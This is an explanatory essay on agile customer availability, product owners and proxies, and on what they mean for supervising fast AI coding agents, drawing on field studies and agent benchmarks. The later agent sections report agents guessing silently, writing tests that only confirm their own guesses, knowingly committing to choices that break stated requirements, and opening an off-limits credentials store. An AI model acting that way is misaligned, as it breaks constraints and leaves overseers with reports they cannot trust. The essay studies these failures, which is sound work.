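# Customer availability and proxy product owners as limits on supervising fast AI agents

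## What does iterative supervision require of the customer?

Agile software development is a family of methods in which a team builds a program in small pieces and shows each piece to the people who need it before going much further. The older approach began with a specification, a document meant to settle in advance everything the program should do. Specifications are hard to get right, partly because people often find out what they want only when they see something that falls short of it. Agile teams therefore replace most of the specification with a repeated cycle of building a little, showing it, getting a judgement and correcting the work. Iterative supervision means steering work by judging successive versions in this way. The judgement has to come from the customer, meaning the person or group whose needs decide whether the work is right, who is not always the one who pays.

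Suppose the owner of an online shop wants a refund form. She describes it in a paragraph: the buyer enters an order number, ticks the items he is returning and gives a reason, and the form works out the refund. The shop sells mugs at $12 each, or three for the price of two. A buyer pays $24 for three mugs and returns one. His refund could reasonably be $12, the label price; $8, a third of what he paid; or nothing, since the two mugs he keeps would have cost $24 without the offer. The owner's paragraph does not cover this case, and programming skill cannot settle it. Whoever wrote a full specification would have had to foresee the case, whereas in an iterative process someone asks the owner when it comes up.

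Real requests leave out much more than this. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced when clients in 100 software jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork, each worth at least $4,000, first stated the requirements missing from their opening requests. On average, clients stated 69.2% of those requirements in the first quarter of the conversation and nearly a third later. The message dates do not show whether building had started by then, so we cannot tell how many of the later requirements came up because the client had seen a draft.

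### The on-site customer and the product owner

Extreme Programming, the agile method Kent Beck set out in *Extreme Programming Explained* (2000), has the person who judges the work sit with the developers. *The XP Customer Role* (Fraser, Martin and colleagues, 2004) quotes Beck's description of this on-site customer as a real customer who answers the developers' questions, "resolve[s] disputes, and set[s] small-scale priorities", and who should be "someone who will really use the system when it is in production". According to *Onsite Customer* (2004), an entry on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, this person comes from the business side, keeps their ordinary job, and decides what each possible feature is worth to the business. The same entry adds that the customer is more commonly a team than one individual. Members of a team may want different things, so early practitioners set a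 rule on a wiki page, also titled *Onsite Customer*, that they must appoint one person to merge their wishes into a single stream of requests. Extreme Programming later made the practice part of a broader one called Whole Team.

When the shop owner sits at the next desk, the programmer can ask the refund question and the owner can answer it in a minute, between parcels.

Scrum, another agile method, calls the person who does this job the product owner. Ken Schwaber and Jeff Sutherland define Scrum in the current Scrum Guide (Scrum Guides, 2020). Work runs in Sprints, fixed periods of a month or less. In each Sprint, the team picks items from an ordered list called the Product Backlog, turns them into a usable piece of product, and inspects the result with stakeholders. The product owner orders the list and is accountable for the value of what the team makes. The Scrum Guide requires the product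 owner to be one person, not a committee, and requires the whole organisation to respect that person's decisions. Only the product owner may cancel a Sprint. Product owners may delegate the work of the role but stay accountable for it.

A product owner need not be the customer and may represent many people, whose interests can differ. *Scrum Guide Expansion Pack* (Jocham, Coleman and Sutherland, 2025), an optional companion to the Scrum Guide, distinguishes the buyer who pays, the decision-maker who authorises the purchase and the end user who works with the product. In the mug shop, one woman is both buyer and decision-maker, and the end user is the shopper with a mug to return. In a hospital or a bank, these roles may be spread across hundreds of people who never meet.

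### Time, knowledge, authority and a close look

Whoever holds the role has to supply four things, and it is easy to have some of them without the rest.

The most obvious requirement is time. A question about refunds comes up when the programmer reaches that part of the form, and a product owner who reads her messages on Fridays can provide far less supervision than one at the next desk, however good her answers are. She also needs to understand the need behind the software, including what buyers expect, what the shop did about returns last Christmas, and why the offer exists.

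Practitioners saw early that the customer needs authority as well as knowledge. On the wiki page *Onsite Customer*, Alistair Cockburn, one of the founders of the agile movement, argued that a developer who follows users around all day gains an understanding but can't resolve disputes that way, and that Extreme Programming needs somebody who can. If the shop's bookkeeper wants to refund nothing on the third mug and the assistant who answers complaints wants to refund $12, only the owner can settle it, even though both of them know the business well.

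The customer must also be willing to look closely. Schwaber and Sutherland's Scrum Guide calls for frequent, diligent inspection and warns teams not to let the Sprint Review, the meeting where stakeholders see the work, become a presentation. The owner might watch a demonstration in which a buyer returns a whole order, see the right sum appear, and nod. Even with the time, knowledge and authority she needed, she would miss the case of the single mug because she never typed it in.

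Field studies have found that the role is often overloaded or unfilled, and many teams use a proxy, a person who answers in place of the customer or the real product owner. In the shop, the proxy would be the assistant. Teams use proxies because they usually have more time than the customer, but they may lack the customer's knowledge and authority. Keith Pitty, another contributor to the wiki page, observed that a proxy can learn the requirements from occasional conversations with the customer, but that disputes tend to arise when a hard decision has to be made.

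### An agent reaches the question

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little direction along the way. A coding agent reads the existing files, writes new code, runs it, and repairs what fails. Jocham and colleagues already accept that a developer on a Scrum team may be automated, provided that at least one developer is human and people remain accountable for the results. Automation of this kind changes the builder's side of the loop but leaves the customer's side as it was.

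The shop owner gives her paragraph to an agent, and within minutes it has built most of a form and run into the problem of the third mug. It can wait for her, ask a proxy, or guess.

If the agent waits, it sends the owner a message and leaves that part of the form alone until she replies. This adds waiting time, which runs from when a question arises to when a person starts to deal with it. The question also takes some of the owner's attention, sometimes needlessly. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents turned written briefs into designs for mechanical parts. Allowing the agents to ask questions corrected all six remaining misreadings of the briefs, but it also produced 45 questions on briefs that were already complete. When the agents could ask only about items they had themselves marked as assumptions, the needless questions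 disappeared, but so did three correct results.

If the agent asks the assistant, she immediately answers $12, because she has always refunded the price on the label. The agent can't tell from her reply that she formed this habit before the three-for-two offer existed.

The agent may instead guess, and some guesses are easier to see than others. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts agents' responses to unclear requests into those that asked a question, those that stated an assumption and went ahead, and those that showed no sign of noticing a gap. If an agent writes "refunds on offers are proportional to the price paid" at the top of its report, the owner can correct it, but she has to find a silent guess herself. Agents may guess partly because of how developers measure them. According to *ClarEval* (2026), existing coding benchmarks reward guessing at the user's intent because they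 score whether the code passes.

Li and colleagues ran two models on their 100 jobs under three conditions and counted the jobs on which the software passed every acceptance test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% when it could not ask the client anything, 49% when it could question the client only before it started building, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash passed 5%, 39% and 71%. The gain from asking is large, but two features of the set-up probably inflate it. The client was a second AI model that held the complete requirements and answered questions with no fixed limit on their number, which is more than most shop owners could offer. The missing information also included plain technical details, such as how the tests would start the program, so some failures in the first condition are weak evidence that the model misjudged the client's needs.

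### A guess that passes every test

Suppose the agent settles on $8. It writes the form, then tests that expect an $8 refund when a customer orders three mugs at the offer price and returns one. Every test passes, but the tests come from the same guess as the code, so they confirm only that the form does what the agent decided it should do. If the owner would have answered "nothing", the shop now loses $8 on every such return, and no test will detect the error.

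The *SWE-Clar* figures cannot show this kind of error, because its tests came from the full requirements and a wrong guess fails them. In ordinary work, nobody can write such a test until somebody has answered the question. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it scored task completion separately from compliance with constraints. It took 48 computer tasks, made their goals, background information or constraints vague or left them out, and tested 20 combinations of model and supporting software in 20,160 runs. Unclear goals reduced completion by 57.2 percentage points, a failure anyone would notice. Unclear constraints reduced completion by only 2.1 points but reduced compliance with the constraints by 73. For instance, an agent might set the right file permissions after opening a credentials store that the full instructions put off limits.

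Those constraints governed what the agent could do while working, so they are only loosely comparable to a refund policy. But in both cases, work continues when a rule is left unstated. The agents' own questions would not have helped much either. Huang and colleagues estimated that most of the violations would have remained even if every agent that asked for clarification had then performed as it did with full instructions. One plausible reason is that agents rarely ask about a rule when nothing suggests it exists.

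A wrong guess differs from specification gaming, which *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. If the shop owner had told the agent to maximise the share of refund requests settled without staff, a form that paid every claim in full would be gaming, because it would meet that objective while losing the shop money. The $8 refund was a wrong guess rather than gaming, because the owner had given the agent no instruction to exploit.

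People can also game a target through an agent. In the course described in *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), students had to reach 100,000 lines of code, and some had agents write filler that ran and passed its own tests. Without the filler, the total fell from 781,000 lines to about 380,000, and only one project still met the target. A less clear-cut case is what *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) calls specification satisficing, in which the agent considers a choice that meets a stated requirement, then commits to one that does not, for a reason it finds acceptable. The customer may be unable to tell any of these cases apart, because in each she receives a finished form and a report that the tests pass.

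### Acceptance and code review

Somebody other than the agent will usually check the form before buyers see it, but code review and acceptance check different things. Code review is the inspection of a code change, mainly for correctness and maintainability, before the team merges it into the shared program. Acceptance is the judgement that the work is what the customer needs. A reviewer who reads the refund code might confirm that it rounds to the cent, refuses to pay the same claim twice and is easy to follow. Those checks are useful, but the form can pass them all and still pay out $8, because they don't test whether that is the refund the customer needs.

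Scrum has a rough counterpart to this distinction. The team may present work at the Sprint Review only if it meets the Definition of Done, the team's written standard of quality. Stakeholders then look at what the team achieved and decide what should happen next. The match is imperfect because the Scrum Guide also lets teams release work before the review, so acceptance can come after the product is in use.

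The two judgements can disagree in either direction, and the more serious case is when the code passes but the software fails to meet the customer's need. *A2Z GameSpec-Bench* (2026) tests how faithfully agents build games from design documents. One game received full credit for its deck-limit rule when evaluators inspected the source code, but in play it handed out a reward without removing the card that the rule said to remove. Somebody could find that fault by trying the program against its written design. An older story on the wiki page *Onsite Customer* concerns software with no such fault. A programmer called Sandip interviews his users and builds what they listed, and the testing department ticks off every requirement. A week after delivery, he finds that everybody still uses the old program. His colleague Frank has had one user, Marco, try each feature as it appeared, and Marco cannot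 wait to start using the new program. The story was invented to advertise the method, but it shows how a list of requirements can leave out things that users need.

Much of the recent evidence on AI-assisted programming covers only code review, which leaves dated records on code-sharing platforms. Decisions to accept or reject the work are harder to trace, because they often happen in conversation or when a user stops using a feature without saying so. A team can review code quickly and carefully and still have too few people who can answer business questions, such as what a returned mug is worth.

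Iterative supervision has two limits here. One is the feedback rate, the number of considered human decisions available per hour or day. A faster agent reaches its next question sooner, but the product owner has no more hours than before. The other is the quality of the answers when someone or something replies in the customer's place.

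## How available are customers in practice, and what follows when they are not?

A customer can be available in some ways but not others. *Non-Technical Individual Skills are Weakly Connected to the Maturity of Agile Practices* (2018) measures customer access with four survey statements: the customer was reachable, developers could contact the customer without bureaucratic hurdles, responses were timely, and the feedback was clear enough to settle open issues.

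The most detailed field studies of the role date from the 2000s, when human programmers set the pace. They therefore describe how well customers kept up with a fairly modest demand for decisions.

### A job for more than one person

Angela Martin studied Extreme Programming customers for her doctorate at Victoria University of Wellington. With Robert Biddle and James Noble, she interviewed 66 people on eleven projects around the world, including customers, programmers, testers, coaches and senior managers. Her thesis, *The Role of Customers in Extreme Programming Projects*, reports that teams thought having an on-site customer was drastically better than working from documents, and that the customers were consistently under pressure and worked long hours. Martin concluded that the practice got excellent results but looked unsustainable, which made it a great risk to projects that relied on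 it.

Some customers underestimated how much time the role would take. *The XP Customer Team* (Martin and Biddle, 2009) describes a woman at a company it calls TernCorp who expected to give the project half her week, so her department reassigned half of her ordinary work. The project soon needed her full-time, but by then she could not renegotiate. She worked longer hours and still fell behind on some of her other commitments. A customer at another company said "We probably needed about three of me", because technical integration problems took up about half the working week.

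Martin and Biddle always found a team behind the person everybody called the customer, and they sorted the team's work into ten roles. A Negotiator gets all the interested parties to agree on what to build, and is usually the person programmers think of as the customer. Diplomats speak for the groups with a stake in the software. A Technical Liaison deals with related projects and specialist departments such as security, a Political Advisor looks out for people who could block the work, and a Geek Interpreter helps the customer talk to programmers. The Super-Secretary keeps track of the requests, and a Customer Coach supports everyone else. The other three roles are acceptance tester, interface designer and technical writer. One person may hold several roles, and most teams worked them out as they went along. *Programmers are from Mars, Customers are from Venus*, by Martin, Noble and Biddle,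 points out that little research or advice existed to guide customers.

Much of a customer's job, besides answering programmers' questions, is getting other people to agree, and that can take whole days before any programmer asks her anything. One customer on a large project told the researchers that if her team had collected formal sign-off for everything, "we'd never actually get anything done". She relied on a senior executive's knowledge of the people involved to judge when to go ahead without it, and the organisation considered the project a success. A manager elsewhere filled the operations department's seat on her steering group with a junior employee because he was free. He lacked the authority to make the necessary decisions, and operations vetoed the system when it was due to launch.

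When the customer was away, programmers often turned to the Super-Secretary. At one company this was a tester, who had become a proxy without anybody appointing her. Programmers asked her whether a piece of work was really done. People in this position always had another formal role, so they could become overloaded too.

Martin's evidence comes from interviews and observation of teams, and includes no log of the customers' hours. Her eleven projects are enough to show how overload comes about, but not to estimate what share of customers are overloaded. Most of her detailed cases also come from organisations where many people had a say in the software.

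### Enthusiasts who could not get a customer

*Quantitative Survey on Extreme Programming Projects* (Rumpe and Schröder, 2014) gives a broader but less detailed picture, based on 45 questionnaires collected in the summer of 2001. More than one person acted as the customer on 55% of the projects, one person on 25%, and nobody on 4.6%. Another 14% of respondents left the question blank, which Rumpe and Schröder thought might mean that they had no on-site customer either. These figures overstate customer availability, because several of the "customers" were project managers, salespeople or programmers standing in for the customer.

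Respondents rated how heavily they used each of twelve Extreme Programming practices. The on-site customer scored badly, mainly because customers were less available than the teams wanted. Rumpe and Schröder listed it as one of the two practices most in need of improvement. The other was the "metaphor", a shared picture of how the system works, which 40% of the projects did not use at all.

Respondents said customers were unavailable because they were busy with other projects, did not want to sit with the team all the time, or worked for a company whose culture had no place for a non-technical person among the engineers. Some customers were present but could not set priorities or describe tests. Respondents disagreed about how much a customer's absence mattered. One called it "very dangerous" because the project lost focus, while another thought it "not too dangerous" because that project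 had clear requirements and regular meetings. The two answers are compatible, because a team with clear requirements has fewer questions to ask.

Rumpe and Schröder acknowledged weaknesses in their sample. Respondents rated 44 of the 45 projects a success and the other a partial success, and all of them wanted to promote the method. Teams whose projects had failed may never have replied, and the researchers had no access to customers. The bias toward enthusiasts makes their complaints about missing customers somewhat more believable, because they had reason to report that the practices worked. But customers were also easy to blame, since nobody asked for their account. Because almost every project was rated a success, the survey cannot show that missing customers made projects fail.

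### A fifth of one person's working time

One project seems to contradict all this. In *On-site customer in an XP project*, Koskela and Abrahamsson (2004) followed a controlled project whose customer was with the team close to 100% of the time. He spent only 21% of his work effort helping the team, which would be a little over eight hours in a 40-hour week.

The size of the project explains part of the difference. Korkala's dissertation, *Customer communication in distributed agile software development* (2015), uses the same project and describes it as an eight-week job in which five or six developers built an intranet application for internal use, with one customer. It puts the customer's presence at 80%, so the "close to 100%" may be too high. Such a customer has few outsiders to persuade. One of the product managers whom Martin interviewed had to reconcile executives, salespeople, marketing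 and support staff, the architect, and representatives of existing and potential buyers. The 21% is best read as the effort of answering one small team, with little of the negotiation that occupied Martin's customers.

Although the role filled a fifth of the day on average, Koskela and Abrahamsson concluded that it was demanding because it required a strong ability to resolve issues rapidly. The average does not show when the questions arrive.

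Suppose the shop owner answers 20 questions a day from her programmer, at five minutes each, and the questions come up throughout the day. If she sits at the next desk, she can answer each one as it comes up and pack mugs in between. If she instead answers them all in one 100-minute block starting at three o'clock, a question that came up at nine in the morning has waited six hours, and in the meantime the programmer has had to guess or work on something else.

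The delay gets worse when one answer leads to the next question. Suppose the owner decides that a returned mug gets an $8 refund. The programmer then needs to know whether the same rule covers a mug that arrived broken and, once the owner has answered that, who pays the postage. If the owner sits at the next desk, all three answers take fifteen minutes. If she answers messages only on Fridays, those fifteen minutes are spread over three weeks.

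So the fraction of her time that the team uses is a poor guide to waiting time. The programmer needs to be able to interrupt her, so she can't spend the remaining 79% on other things, such as travel or long meetings. According to Korkala, Extreme Programming at first required this constant presence but later required only a customer who can contribute to weekly and quarterly planning.

Koskela and Abrahamsson warn that having a customer on site also has a drawback, because it may create a false sense of confidence in the system. Jokela and Abrahamsson, in *Usability assessment of an extreme programming project* (2004), suggest how this could happen. They assessed a controlled Extreme Programming project and found that the method pays almost no attention to usability, however closely the customer works with the team. A customer who has watched a program grow for eight weeks knows where every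 button is, so she may be especially unlikely to notice that a newcomer can't find them.

### When the answers do not come

*The Myth of the On-Site Customer*, a practitioner article from Modern Analyst, says that late answers delay development and force developers to make their best guess.

Hoda, Noble and Marshall (2011), in *The impact of inadequate customer collaboration on self-organizing Agile teams*, studied how teams fare in this position. Their three-year study involved 30 practitioners from 16 software organisations in New Zealand and India. They found that lack of customer involvement was one of the biggest challenges the teams faced, and that customers took part less than agile methods demand. They also traced the causes and the harm to the teams, and described the workarounds teams used to keep practising agile methods without enough customer involvement.

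They were concerned with self-organising teams, which decide among themselves how to do the work. Hoda's thesis, *Self-Organizing Agile Teams*, which her university put online in 2021, names two outside conditions as critical for such teams: support from senior management and the level of customer involvement. A team can decide how to build a refund form, but it needs the customer to settle the shop's refund policy, so its freedom is of limited use when the customer doesn't answer. The thesis draws on 58 practitioners from 23 organisations in the same two countries. The two samples probably overlap, so counting them as independent confirmation would be a mistake.

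Practitioners' accounts can establish that teams feel the lack of a customer. Measuring what it costs them requires a comparison between projects.

### Daily contact and overruns

Moløkken-Østvold and Furulund, in *The Relationship between Customer Collaboration and Software Project Overruns*, made such a comparison at a Norwegian software contractor with about 300 employees. In 2006, they interviewed the managers of 18 completed projects and compared the hours that each project took with the hours that the contractor had estimated. Their measure of overrun is

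$$\text{BREbias} = \frac{\text{actual effort} - \text{estimated effort}}{\min(\text{actual effort},\ \text{estimated effort})}$$

A project estimated at 1,000 hours that takes 1,250 scores 0.25, an overrun of 25%. A negative score means the project took less effort than estimated.

The 11 projects where the contractor and the customer communicated every day had a mean score of 0.09 and a median of 0.19, while the other seven had a mean of 0.58 and a median of 0.35. A Kruskal-Wallis test, which compares ranks and so gives extreme values less weight, produced p = 0.023. If contact and overruns were unrelated, a difference this large would come up about 2% of the time.

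The individual project data in the paper's appendix give a slightly different mean (0.55) and median (0.29) for the seven projects. Two of these projects account for most of the gap in the means. One took 4,268 hours against an estimate of 1,582, and the other took 11,000 against 5,600. The mean for the remaining five is 0.24.

The contractor's technical knowledge could also explain the difference, since programmers who have built something similar before will estimate it better whether or not they talk to the customer every day. The contractor had good knowledge of the type of system on seven of the 11 projects with daily contact, but on only two of the seven without it. Eighteen projects are too few to separate the two influences properly, but sorting them by technical knowledge is still informative. Where the knowledge was good, the seven projects with daily contact came out close to their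 estimates on average, and the two without it overran by 29% and 35%. Where it was only adequate, the four projects with daily contact overran by between 19% and 39%, and the four without it by 8%, 22%, 96% and 170%. In that last group, daily contact seems to have prevented very large overruns more than it reduced ordinary ones, but that impression depends on only two projects.

Project size is a less likely explanation, because the projects with daily contact were larger on average, and larger projects had the higher mean overrun. Moløkken-Østvold and Furulund point out that frequent contact may itself result from a good and trusting relationship, and that customers may call more often when a project is in trouble. If they do, the comparison would understate the benefit of contact.

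Moløkken-Østvold and Furulund also asked the managers to rate each customer's ability to collaborate, knowledge of IT, decisiveness and clarity about goals. Projects with better-rated customers had a mean overrun of 0.23 and the rest 0.33, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.35). In an earlier survey of 307 Norwegian software professionals, however, respondents ranked competent customers who could make decisions first among their reasons for avoiding overruns. Moløkken-Østvold and Furulund suspect that people are too eager to blame overruns on the customer, which is a reason for some caution about Rumpe and Schröder's respondents as well.

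### Contact and defects

Korkala's dissertation compares four eight-week projects, including the one that Koskela and Abrahamsson studied. Korkala and two co-authors counted how many of each team's tasks were defect fixes.

| Customer's contact with the team | Share of tasks spent on defects |
|---|---|
| On site 80% of the time | 6.3% |
| Same building, face to face on demand, otherwise email | 9.4% |
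| Same city, face to face at the start and end of each iteration, otherwise email | 24.7% |
| Different city, on site for the first two weeks, then email and telephone | 41.8% |

The four projects built different products for different customers. The project with the on-site customer produced an intranet application and the others produced mobile software, so the kind of product could account for some of the difference in their results. The study also lacked defect data for the first release of the same-building project.

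That project's customers did not sit with the team, yet its rate was close to the on-site one. A team member recalled that one customer "was almost always there in the room next to us". This would fit the idea that a customer needs to be reachable more than constantly involved. However, Korkala and his co-authors write that the customer stated the initial requirements and then left the team to finish the product without support or feedback. If so, contact can't explain much of the low rate.

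Only the team whose customer had moved to email and telephone kept usable records of repair time. It spent 740 minutes on faults that came from the developers or the platform, and 1,210 minutes on faults that the researchers thought better communication with the customer would have prevented. The faults attributed to poor communication were mostly features that did not work as the customer expected. They took up none of the repair time in the first release, 74% in the second and 77% in the third. The first-release figure means little, because the login was the only feature in that release that the customer could comment on.

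The table counts tasks, which can be small. The logged repairs total 32.5 hours, less than one person's working week, on a project that occupied a whole team for two months. But the log may well be incomplete. It shows only 80 minutes of repairs for the last release, even though the team cancelled all other features planned for that release to concentrate on defects.

The customers chose to rely on email, although the researchers encouraged them to use richer channels. One said, "Emails will do just fine, they are enough". The teams sent them short status reports that listed each feature as started or done. On two of the three projects that used these reports, the customers gave no feedback on them, and on the third the customer replied once. The reports seem to have given them little to comment on, since the shop owner would learn nothing about the $8 from reading "refund form: done".

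### Evidence from later years

Agile methods have since become common practice, and complaints about the customer's side have continued. *Requirements Engineering Practice and Problems in Agile Projects* (2017), an international survey, traces rework and dissatisfied customers to hidden requirements that were obvious to the customer, and to product owners and clients who lacked experience or clarity. More time with the same people would only partly solve this, because someone who finds a requirement obvious may not think to mention it until the software gets it wrong.

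Research since 2020 gives better evidence that the customer's role matters than of how often customers are absent. *A Framework of Critical Success Factors for Agile Software Development* (2026), a synthesis of earlier studies, lists customer involvement among 21 factors that may contribute to a project's success and links it particularly to scope, meaning what the project sets out to deliver. Its evidence is only as recent and as sound as the studies it combines. The freelance jobs in *SWE-Clar* are more recent evidence that customers' answers are still needed, because clients kept adding requirements as the conversation continued.

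The use of substitutes has persisted too. *Alignment of Stakeholder Expectations about User Involvement in Agile Software Development* (2021) reports how people in one organisation answered when asked who should be the main representative of the users on a project. Their answers fell into five groups: end users, product owners, subject matter experts, client managers and client proxies. Only the end users are certain to use the software. The interviews confirmed that the product owner was central in that organisation and that subject matter experts were heavily involved.

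## What is lost when a proxy answers for the customer?

A programmer who can't reach the owner of the mug shop can usually reach her assistant. The assistant answers quickly and means well, but she can fail the programmer in three ways.

The proxy may not know what the customer needs. She usually answers $12, for example, without noticing that a buyer who paid $24 and gets $12 back has bought two mugs for the price of one.

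The assistant may filter or distort what the customer said. Suppose she does ask the owner, who replies that buyers who change their minds get nothing for the third mug, but buyers whose mug arrived broken get $8. She tells the programmer only "$8". Perhaps she was in a hurry, or perhaps she handles complaints and prefers a rule that causes fewer of them. Either way, the programmer gets only half of the owner's answer and thinks it is complete.

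The assistant may also lack the authority to decide. Suppose the owner has never considered how much to refund. The assistant thinks it through and settles on $8, and the programmer builds the form that way. A month later, the bookkeeper objects and the owner decides to give no refund. The assistant had predicted a decision that was the owner's to make, and until the owner made it, there was no policy for her to know or misreport.

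The programmer can't tell these failures apart when the answer arrives, but they need different remedies. An assistant who lacks knowledge needs more contact with the owner and the buyers. Filtering stops if the programmer talks to the owner directly. The assistant can decide the refund only if the owner delegates that decision to her, however much she knows.

All three problems come up in Lohan's interviews with members of seven Scrum teams at two organisations (*Extending Agile Systems Development*, 2012). Six of the ten team members worried about the timeliness and quality of the requirements that proxies supplied. One developer complained that the proxy misunderstood the customer and sometimes filtered the requirements. A member of another team had a proxy who answered hesitantly or promised to find out. On a third team, people had occasionally finished planning their work only to receive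 a note telling them to do something else. Those plans, like a proxy's answers, could be overturned because the people who agreed on them did not have the final say.

### Seventeen companies and their go-betweens

Keil and Carmel (1995), in *Customer-Developer Links in Software Development*, compared how developers heard from customers in successful and unsuccessful projects. In 1994, they visited 17 companies, of which six built software for their own use and 11 sold it, and interviewed a development manager at each for about two hours. Each manager was asked for one relatively successful and one relatively unsuccessful project, judged by the manager's own standard. Three companies supplied only a successful project, which left 31 projects and 14 matched pairs. Pairing helps because two projects at the same company share much of their setting.

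For each project, Keil and Carmel counted the "links" between customers and developers, using a list of 15 kinds that included interviews, prototypes, support lines and trade shows. In a direct link, customers and developers deal with each other. In an indirect link, developers deal with a proxy, who is either an intermediary through whom they communicate with customers or a surrogate, someone they treat as a customer but who isn't one.

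The more successful projects averaged 5.4 links and the less successful ones 3.2, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. The more successful project had more links in 11 of the 14 pairs. Ten of the 14 less successful projects had at most one direct link, but Keil and Carmel don't give the matching count for the more successful projects.

The averages are weaker evidence against proxies than they may appear, because an intermediary counts as a link, so adding a go-between raised a project's score. The averages support having several ways to hear from customers. The case against proxies depends more on the managers' ratings and stories.

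Managers rated how much each link between customers and developers had helped to improve the product, from 1 (very ineffective) to 5 (very effective). In the successful custom projects, intermediaries from the company's information systems department averaged 2.8, though only four projects contributed to that figure. Workshops with customers averaged 5.0, prototypes of the user interface 4.0, and interviews 3.5. Direct links were not always useful, since email and bulletin boards averaged only 2.5. Companies used intermediaries anyway, on seven of the 12 custom projects, and some makers of packaged software had as many as six layers of people between customer and developer.

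All of this evidence came from development managers, who chose the projects and judged their success. A manager who remembers a project as a failure may also remember its customers as distant. Because managers rated a link lower if the project had gone badly, Keil and Carmel left unsuccessful projects out of the ratings. They also acknowledged that correlation does not imply causation. A project that is going well may attract users who want to be involved, and one that is short of money may have to cut its workshops.

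The managers described proxies who knew a good deal, but not about the users' current work. An airline designed a system for all its ticket and gate agents by consulting only those who handled international flights, although the domestic agents were far more numerous. A manufacturer that was closing shipping centres told its developers to consult only supervisors, so that workers would not hear about the closures. The workers who would use the system therefore could not point out what it lacked. Elsewhere, the supposed users had left the job three to five years earlier.

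Consulting the real user isn't always enough. A hotel chain wanted to manage its annual conference itself after years of paying an outside firm to do it. The employee who would use the new system had little experience of running the conference, because the year before she had followed the outside consultant's instructions. The developers used the consultant as a proxy and took their requirements from him or her, and the system did not satisfy the customer. But the employee knew less than the consultant did, and the developers probably couldn't have got good requirements from the employee alone.

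At a company that sold hardware and software, the marketing staff insisted on defining the product themselves. When the development manager objected that their version missed the programme's main objectives, they offered to change the objectives. He called the result "a dismal failure". The marketing staff had more than enough authority over the developers, but he doubted that they understood what the product should be.

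Telephone support staff are proxies, since they stand between customers and developers, but managers of successful packaged products gave support lines an average rating of 4.3, the highest of any link in that group. Sales and marketing staff averaged 2.8. Keil and Carmel attribute the success of support lines partly to the task, since these companies were mostly improving existing products, and partly to how the companies treated support staff. Managers invested in them and trusted them, and at two companies the staff were in such close contact with the developers that managers saw them as an extension of the team. Support staff also hear from people who are using the product, whereas salespeople spend much of their time with people who have yet to buy it. The gap may also reflect the old antipathy between technical and sales departments, since development managers gave the ratings.

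### Five criteria for a representative

In *Balancing Agility and Discipline* (2003), Barry Boehm and Richard Turner asked for customer representatives who are collaborative, representative, authorised, committed and knowledgeable. Proxies are often collaborative and committed, because teams turn to people who are willing to answer. Real customers can lack both qualities. Karl Wiegers, a consultant who wrote about on-site customers for Modern Analyst, describes a customer representative who had a desk among the developers and, according to a colleague, "still managed to avoid us all".

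A proxy must both represent the users and know their work, and can meet one requirement without the other. The airline's international agents knew their own work but did not represent the domestic agents. The hotel employee was going to be the system's user, so she represented its users perfectly, but she knew little about the work.

Wiegers advises against three kinds of proxy: former users, managers of the users, and developers who think they can speak for users. But he says a former user may do a good job if they keep in touch with current users or if the work changes slowly, and developers can represent the users of software made for developers. One small toolmaker in Keil and Carmel's study relied on its developers in this way, and its manager found the requirements easy to establish because the developers were their own customers.

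How much authority a representative needs depends on the job. In *Alignment of Stakeholder Expectations about User Involvement in Agile Software Development*, researchers asked people at a New Zealand insurance and finance company to rate eight characteristics a product owner might need. Authority was the only one that everyone, including the product owner, placed in the highest category. For the subject matter expert, who advised the team on the business, everyone placed knowledge of the business and product in the highest category, but most placed authority one category lower. These are the expectations of 11 people at one company, and they do not show that authority leads to better software.

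The same researchers noticed that a team could end up with a proxy without choosing one. The business analysts, who turn business needs into requirements, expected less of the product owner's time than their colleagues did. The researchers warned that the team might start relying on the analysts instead of him, which would raise the risk of missing or misunderstood requirements and might lead him to withdraw further.

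None of the five criteria deals directly with filtering. They describe someone who can make decisions, but much of a proxy's work is carrying messages. The shop assistant could be helpful, dedicated and well informed and still forget to mention that the $8 was only for broken mugs. The simplest protection is for the programmer to write down the rule as he understood it and have the owner read it.

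### Customers who cannot all sit with the team

The objections to proxies are most convincing when there is a single, nearby customer. Wiegers worked on a chemical-tracking system at Kodak whose largest group of users was several hundred chemists. Don, an experienced chemist, gathered their requests with help from colleagues who had specialised needs, and decided when they couldn't agree. Three other people each represented a smaller group. None of the four spent more than about a quarter of their working time on the project, and Wiegers considered the arrangement a great success. A chemist picked at random would have been a real user, but he would have known mainly his own needs and had no authority over anyone else's.

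Large companies have the additional problem that the person with the most authority has the least time. Bass (2014), in *How Product Owner Teams Scale Agile Methods to Large Distributed Enterprises*, interviewed 46 practitioners at eight international companies, on projects with between 12 and 1,000 people. Most had clients in one country and developers in another. The sponsors were usually senior executives who could not spare the time to work out what they needed in detail, let alone explain it to everyone building the software. Groups of people had therefore formed around the product owner role, and Bass identified nine functions that they performed:

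| Function | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Groom | Gathers requirements from the client |
| Prioritiser | Puts requirements in order of value to the business |
| Release master | Manages and approves release plans |
| Communicator | Keeps people at different sites in touch |
| Traveller | Spends time with the client to learn its needs first-hand |
| Intermediary | Deals with senior executives and explains the business to the teams |
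| Technical architect | Coordinates the design across teams |
| Governor | Makes sure that projects follow company policies |
| Risk assessor | Evaluates technical complexity |

The architect, governor and risk assessor deal mainly with technical matters and company rules, so "proxy" describes only part of what such a team does. The traveller role addresses a proxy's lack of knowledge. A proxy product owner usually spent the first one to three months of a project at the client's site, and some projects kept people there throughout to answer the developers' questions.

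Bass also describes a case in which nobody held the role. A project manager at a major bank found client representatives there, but no one who made real decisions about the project. One oversight group met every two weeks and another every four to six. The bank's status reports showed his projects as green or just turning amber, when he would have marked all of them red. A proxy with the authority to decide would probably have served him better than these representatives, even if she made some mistakes.

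A later study, *Tailoring Product Ownership in Large-Scale Agile* (Bass and Haxby, 2018), draws on interviews with 93 practitioners from 21 organisations, probably including some of the same people. Bass and Haxby write that the purpose of an intermediary is to be more available than the sponsor. The intermediaries still invited sponsors to important demonstrations and asked for their comments, which gave sponsors a chance to correct a wrong answer. Bass and Haxby warn against the sponsor who delegates problems and "believes in magic", and against the intermediary who wants to "put own stamp on everything", which is a form of distortion.

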